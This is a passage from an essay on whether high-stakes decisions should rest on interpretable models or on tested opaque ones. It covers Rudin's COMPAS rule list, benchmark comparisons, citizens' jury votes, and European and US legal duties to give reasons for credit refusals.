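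Agreement across methods is harder to interpret. For the model 2*x*₁ + *x*₂, the gradient and Integrated Gradients can rank the two features in opposite orders and both be right, because they measure different things. Schuster and Boge require the methods to have the same goal, but "explain this decision" is too vague to ensure they do. If the goal is as precise as "show what happens if this applicant earns 5,000 more", running the model gives the result directly. Schuster and Boge accept that consistent explanations may all be wrong, so they present robustness as a necessary condition, not as proof.

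### Whether the two standards compete

In principle, Durán would accept a well-tested model that nobody can explain, while Schuster and Boge would not, because they treat robust explanations as a precondition for trusting a deep network. The medical examples favour Durán. Doctors were right to prescribe aspirin before they could explain it, and requiring an explanation first would have kept a useful drug from patients without making anyone safer.

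In practice, each standard depends on the other. LIME and SHAP can themselves be more or less reliable, so their users need evidence that they work, and the robustness criteria are a way to collect some. LIME uses only the model's outputs, so it is closer to a test of behaviour than to an inspection, although Durán classes it with methods that reveal an algorithm's inner workings.

Explanations can also make a test record more informative by suggesting which cases to test next. For example, saliency maps led DeGrave and colleagues to swap the markers on the X-rays, which confirmed that the COVID-19 networks relied on those markers. Testing the networks on a thousand more X-rays from the original sources would have made their record look better without revealing this fault.

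How much a hospital should spend on further testing and on explanations depends on where it will use the model. Testing 300 more of its own patients without finding an error would lower the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to 0.5%, which is useful if the hospital will use the model only on similar patients. If it plans to share the model with clinics that use different scanners, it may learn more by asking a radiologist to check the explanations for features that those scanners would change, then testing the model on images with those features altered.

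## Interpretable models and legal duties to give reasons

Testing an opaque model and explaining its outputs both take the model as given. Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, such as parole, loans or medical treatment, people should build an interpretable model from the start. Whether they can do so without losing accuracy depends on the kind of data. Laws in Europe and the United States do not dictate which kind of model to use, but they often require decision-makers to give reasons.

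### A dilemma for explanations

Rudin's main argument is that an explanation of an opaque model either makes the model unnecessary or is sometimes wrong. If the explanation always agreed with the model, people could use it instead of the model. An explanation that matches the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and someone reading a single explanation can't tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.

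Even close agreement with a model's predictions would not prove that an explanation relies on the same factors as the model. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a secret arrest-prediction tool. The linear model depended on race even after controlling for age and criminal history, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a linear model may give weight to race only because it cannot capture the nonlinear effects of the other two.

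The dilemma applies most strongly to explanations meant to replace the whole model. A narrower statement can be exactly true of an opaque model without replacing it. If a bank's network refuses everyone who has an unpaid court judgment, then "you have an unpaid court judgment" fully explains the refusal of an applicant who has one, even though it doesn't explain how the network decides other applications. Such statements are hard to prove for a large model.

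Rudin also objects to COMPAS on practical grounds. It does not consider how serious the current crime is. Judges are supposed to add that themselves, but many may not know it is missing. COMPAS also needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, the chance of at least one error on a form with 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or 73%, compared with 3% on a form with three entries.

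Three facts are enough for Rudin's alternative, a rule list that predicts arrest within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found this list by minimising

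share of training cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules

With *λ* = 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. On data from Broward County in Florida, the list had true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS. A defendant can check her age and record against the list in a few seconds. Readable rules can still be unfair, but people can see and dispute them. She could object, for instance, that the first rule treats men and women differently.

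### How much accuracy a readable model loses

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy necessarily requires opacity, particularly for tables with meaningful columns. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, compared opaque and interpretable models on 24 real data sets from areas such as credit, marketing and health. Two of the methods, LightGBM and XGBoost, are boosted trees. RuleFit adds up weighted if-then rules. EBM, the explainable boosting machine, adds up one function for each feature and one for each of a few selected pairs:

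score = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ)

A reader can plot each function and see, for example, how the score changes with income. The results were:

| Model | Average AUC | Average number of parts to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.9094 | 3,051 leaves |
| EBM | 0.9080 | 2,278 table cells |
| XGBoost | 0.9079 | 1,674 leaves |
| RuleFit | 0.9003 | 133 rules and terms |

Given 1,000 pairs of borrowers, each with one who repaid and one who defaulted, LightGBM's boosted trees would rank about 909 pairs correctly, EBM 908 and RuleFit's list of rules 900. Switching from boosted trees to EBM would therefore make almost no difference to ranking accuracy on average, while a list of rules would rank about nine fewer pairs correctly.

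However, nobody can keep 2,278 cells in mind, so it is debatable whether EBM is interpretable in the sense of being small enough to read directly. A single decision is much easier to read than the whole model, because the reader only has to look up one value on each curve. Krishnamoorthy's count also overstates the difficulty, since neighbouring cells on a smooth curve are easier to follow than leaves scattered over hundreds of trees.

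Compact models can even perform best when data are scarce. On three medical data sets with between 155 and 768 patients, the better of Krishnamoorthy's two new compact models had an AUC 0.005 to 0.010 higher than every competing model. The COMPAS data and a set of credit card defaults were among the hardest for all the models to predict. That fits Rudin's experience with COMPAS, where the data contained little extra signal for a more complicated model to use.

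Average scores hide some large losses in performance on individual data sets. *XNNTab* (2025) reports F1 scores for seven data sets. On one, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On another, they scored 0.358 and 0.974, but a decision tree reached 0.932. A lender who tried only logistic regression on the second data set would wrongly conclude that an opaque model was necessary. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets and found no stable ranking for classification, so a lender has to try several. They also found that methods designed to produce very small models took much longer to train.

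The strongest recent evidence against Rudin's premise comes from tabular foundation models. These are large networks that train in advance on many tables, mostly artificial ones, and then make predictions for a new table by reading its labelled rows as examples. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, give the rankings on TabArena, a benchmark of 51 data sets. The ranking uses Elo points, as in chess, where a lead of 400 points means winning about ten times out of eleven. The last column is the average percentage by which the best method on each data set would reduce this method's error:

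| Method | Elo | Possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM, tuned | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| EBM, tuned | 1,254 | 20.6% |
| Random forest, tuned | 1,173 | 22.7% |
| Linear model, tuned | 988 | 33.8% |

EBM beats the random forest, a kind of model that Breiman gave an F for interpretability. LightGBM would beat EBM on about 71% of data sets, though usually not by much. The foundation model would beat EBM on about 98%, and EBM's error is very roughly a fifth higher than the foundation model's. Tuned neural networks and boosted trees led the original *TabArena* (2025) when it first appeared. Rudin's premise therefore holds up well against the opaque models that people used for tabular data until recently, but less well against the best ones of late 2026.

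Readable models may narrow this difference by learning from opaque ones. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a foundation model to choose which pairs of features an additive model should include. With four pairs chosen this way, EBM ranked above XGBoost on a collection of regression data sets. Rudin accepts using opaque models in this way, for discovery and as a benchmark for accuracy.

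Readability can also improve accuracy over the course of a project. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records dating back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Readable results exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly. Benchmarks cannot measure this benefit because their data sets never change.

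### Images and language

A rule about income refers to the same thing for every applicant, but a rule about the brightness of pixel 4,017 may refer to a cat's ear in one photograph and the sky in the next. To recognise a cat anywhere in a picture, a model has to combine pixels into edges, edges into shapes and shapes into parts of an animal. Deep networks succeed because they learn these combinations themselves. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise finds that deep networks generally do best where data are plentiful, while additive models remain competitive on tabular data.

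Words have clearer meanings than pixels, but those meanings depend on context. A short list of word weights cannot show how "not" changes "bad" in "not bad", and a list of rules for every combination of words would be far too long to read. Even Anthropic's attribution graphs leave much of a small language model's computation unexplained.

Rudin thinks image models can be made somewhat interpretable without losing accuracy, for example through case-based reasoning, in which a model compares a new picture with typical examples. A doctor could then see that the model classified a lump as malignant because its edge resembled the edge in an earlier case. But if a deep network measures the resemblance, the doctor still can't see why it rates the two edges as similar. The choice between a readable model and an opaque one therefore arises mostly with tabular data, which includes most data on credit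 and criminal records.

### What accuracy leaves out for the person refused

London's case for judging medical systems by their results is about patients as a group. Someone refused a loan is concerned with a single decision, and knowing that the lender is right 90% of the time doesn't tell her whether it was right about her. To find out, she needs to know which facts the lender used, so that she can correct a wrong entry or point out something missing from the record. If the decision was right, she may still want to know what to change before applying again.

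Rueda, Delgado Rodríguez and colleagues (2022), in *“Just” accuracy?*, make a related argument about scarce medical resources, using donated livers as their example. They distinguish outcome-oriented justice from procedural fairness. Outcome-oriented justice depends on an allocation's results, such as the number of years of life it saves, and here accuracy matters most. Procedural fairness requires decision-makers to avoid bias, be open about their criteria and answer for the result. Rueda and colleagues argue that decision-makers cannot do this if nobody can explain the ranking.

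This argument answers London well when patients compete for treatment. Giving one patient aspirin takes nothing from another, but a liver given to one patient is no longer available to the next, who can reasonably ask why she did not get it. The argument is weaker as a case for explaining each output, because a hospital could publish its criteria, test the system for bias and let patients appeal to a doctor without knowing how a network combined the data. Rueda and colleagues also accept that accuracy and explainability need not conflict. When they don't, fairness is a reason to prefer the model that has both.

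### Two citizens' juries

In February 2019, researchers in England put the trade-off to members of the public. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report on two citizens' juries, in Manchester and Coventry. Each had 18 members, whom the organisers chose to resemble the English population. The jurors spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four situations: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants and dealing with offenders who might reoffend. In each, they chose between three imaginary systems:

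- **System A** was less accurate than a human expert but explained its decisions fully.
- **System B** was as accurate as an expert and gave a partial explanation, namely which facts mattered but not how.
- **System C** was more accurate than an expert and gave no explanation.

The 36 jurors voted as follows:

| | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
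| System A | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| System B | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| System C | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

In the stroke and kidney cases, the jurors wanted the decision most likely to save a life. Some noted that stroke patients seldom ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. In the job case, they saw less need for accuracy because there may be no single best candidate, and they thought a rejected applicant could learn from an explanation. In the case about offenders, they worried about biased data and wanted explanations to support rehabilitation.

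The kidney vote may not contradict Rueda and colleagues as much as it seems to, because the jurors thought mainly of patients who had been matched with a kidney. One juror compared the result to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order in which the balls came up. A patient who had been passed over several times might want to know why. The choice of witnesses may also have affected the vote. In the medical scenarios they included a patient waiting for a kidney, but in the other two they were people who would use the systems, not people the systems would judge.

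The votes also depend on a trade-off that the organisers built in. They chose the accuracy levels to give the jurors a clear choice, not to match real systems. The Florida rule list suggests that explanations may not reduce accuracy in criminal justice, where jurors most wanted them. Opinions on recruitment were also less settled than the totals suggest. The Manchester jurors split equally between the three systems, while 14 of the 18 in Coventry chose system B. None of the scenarios involved a loan. Recruitment is probably the closest, because a rejected candidate, like a rejected borrower, can try again.

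van der Veer and colleagues conclude that a single rule entitling people to explanations in all circumstances may not serve their interests. Hildt similarly finds that the importance of explanations in medicine varies a good deal with the tool and how doctors use it.

### European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions, for instance where a contract requires such a decision. In that case the person can give her point of view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". An explicit right to an explanation of the decision appears only in recital 71, which is part of the introductory text and not binding by itself.

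The EU Court of Justice (CJEU) clarified these duties in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed the rest was a trade secret.

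An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the company to disclose far more, including the data about CK, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different people get the same value. The company would also have to list the scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that this information was accurate.

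The Court set a different standard. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (CJEU, 2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can tell which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it, but it may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. According to the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), a company that believes the information contains a trade secret must disclose the secret to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

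Rudin had complained that the GDPR did not make clear whether an explanation had to be accurate or faithful to the model. The ruling partly answers this, since it refers to principles "actually applied". A list from LIME describes a surrogate, so a claimant could argue that it does not meet this standard, though the ruling did not decide that point. A lender with a readable points table could avoid this dispute by describing the table.

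Companies cannot easily escape these duties by having one company calculate a score and another make the decision. The Court had already held in its SCHUFA ruling that calculating a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. But Article 22 may not apply if a loan officer considers the score along with other evidence and reaches her own conclusion.

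Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, covers some of these cases. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as the trade association Leaseurope notes.

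It is unclear whether this right applies yet. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a plain reading it already applies. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and a lender could argue that until they apply, no credit model is legally high-risk and nobody can use the right. Until a court or an amendment settles this, an applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

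### US rules on refusing credit

US law imposes a narrower duty, which applies whether or not a computer made the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, lenders must state the principal reasons and cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Under the regulation's official commentary, the reasons must relate to factors the scoring system actually used.

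The commentary requires less detail. It advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and it allows a lender to name a factor, such as "length of residence", without saying how or why it counted against the applicant. Among other methods for choosing the reasons, it describes selecting the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those who only just passed. These two baselines can produce different reasons.

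### One refusal, from scores to letter

Suppose a bank awards points for four factors and lends to anyone with at least 60. An applicant gets 54. With invented numbers, the two comparisons are:

| | Applicant | All applicants | Difference | Just-approved applicants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 14 | 20 | −6 | 16 | −2 |
| Existing debt | 10 | 15 | −5 | 17 | −7 |
| Length of credit history | 12 | 16 | −4 | 13 | −1 |
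| Payment record | 18 | 14 | +4 | 14 | +4 |
| Total | 54 | 65 | −11 | 60 | −6 |

The differences are attributions. For a score that adds up points, SHAP with all applicants as its baseline would give exactly the numbers in the first column of differences. To write the letter, the bank drops the positive number, sorts the negative ones and puts the largest into words. The main reason it gives her is "income" if it compares her with all applicants, but "existing debt" if it compares her with those who just passed.

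Suppose the bank gives 14 points for any income between 25,000 and 40,000, and 17 points for debts below 10,000. The applicant earns 30,000 and owes 10,500. She reads "income" at the top of the letter, takes a second job and applies again with an income of 36,000. Her score is still 54. If she had paid off 600 of her debt instead, she would have scored 61 points and got the loan.

The letter was true, because her income did earn her fewer points than average. It misled her because she read a comparison with other people as advice about what to change. The attributions were correct, and no surrogate was involved. If the bank had published its points table, she could have seen that a few thousand more in income would make no difference.

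An opaque model has no table for the bank to publish, and attributions cannot guarantee that a suggested change would move the score in the right direction. The main reason for her result may also depend on which of several equally good models the bank trained. The bank can avoid the problem with attributions by running the model on altered applications and telling her that 600 less debt would have been enough, which is close to what the EU Court suggested. Rudin objects that the smallest change may not be the easiest for this person. Someone about to get a large pay rise would rather hear what income she needs, so the bank should offer several changes or let her try her own.

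All this assumes that the bank is honest. Baniecki and Biecek's survey, *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, documents how a model's owner can make explanations look acceptable when the model is not. An applicant who sees only the letter cannot detect this, which is a good reason to give regulators access to the model itself.

### Explaining how an institution chose its model

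Theunissen and Browning argue for institutional explanations, their term for accounts of how people designed and tested a system. They compare medical AI to surgery, where patients sign a consent form because they trust the training, licensing and supervision of surgeons, not because the form proves that the operation is safe. Without that trust, a more detailed form would not help. In their view, accuracy scores and heatmaps likewise mean little to a doctor unless she has grounds to trust the people who produced them.

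Such an account would include choices that no attribution shows. Someone at the bank set the pass mark at 60 points, and in doing so decided how many good borrowers to turn away for each defaulter avoided. Someone also decided which past loans to learn from, whether to try a readable model, and who would check the results next year. A hospital makes a similar choice in deciding how many false alarms to accept for each cancer found. Theunissen and Browning want institutions to state these values openly and to remain responsible for a system's accuracy after they start using it.

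Their proposal has an obvious weakness, since an institution describing its own conduct has every reason to describe it favourably. Rudin suggests two policies that would make part of the account easier to check. The stricter one would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. The milder one would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

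The stricter policy would rule out COMPAS, if the Florida result holds elsewhere. For loans, it would lead to disputes about what "equally well" means, because a lender could nearly always find an opaque model that is slightly more accurate. The milder policy avoids this by leaving the judgement to others. If a bank reports that its network ranks 909 pairs of borrowers in 1,000 correctly and a readable model ranks 908, a regulator can ask why customers should accept an opaque model for one more correct pair. The regulator would also need to check that the bank had seriously tried to build a good readable model, since a bank that prefers its network could easily compare it with a badly tuned readable model.
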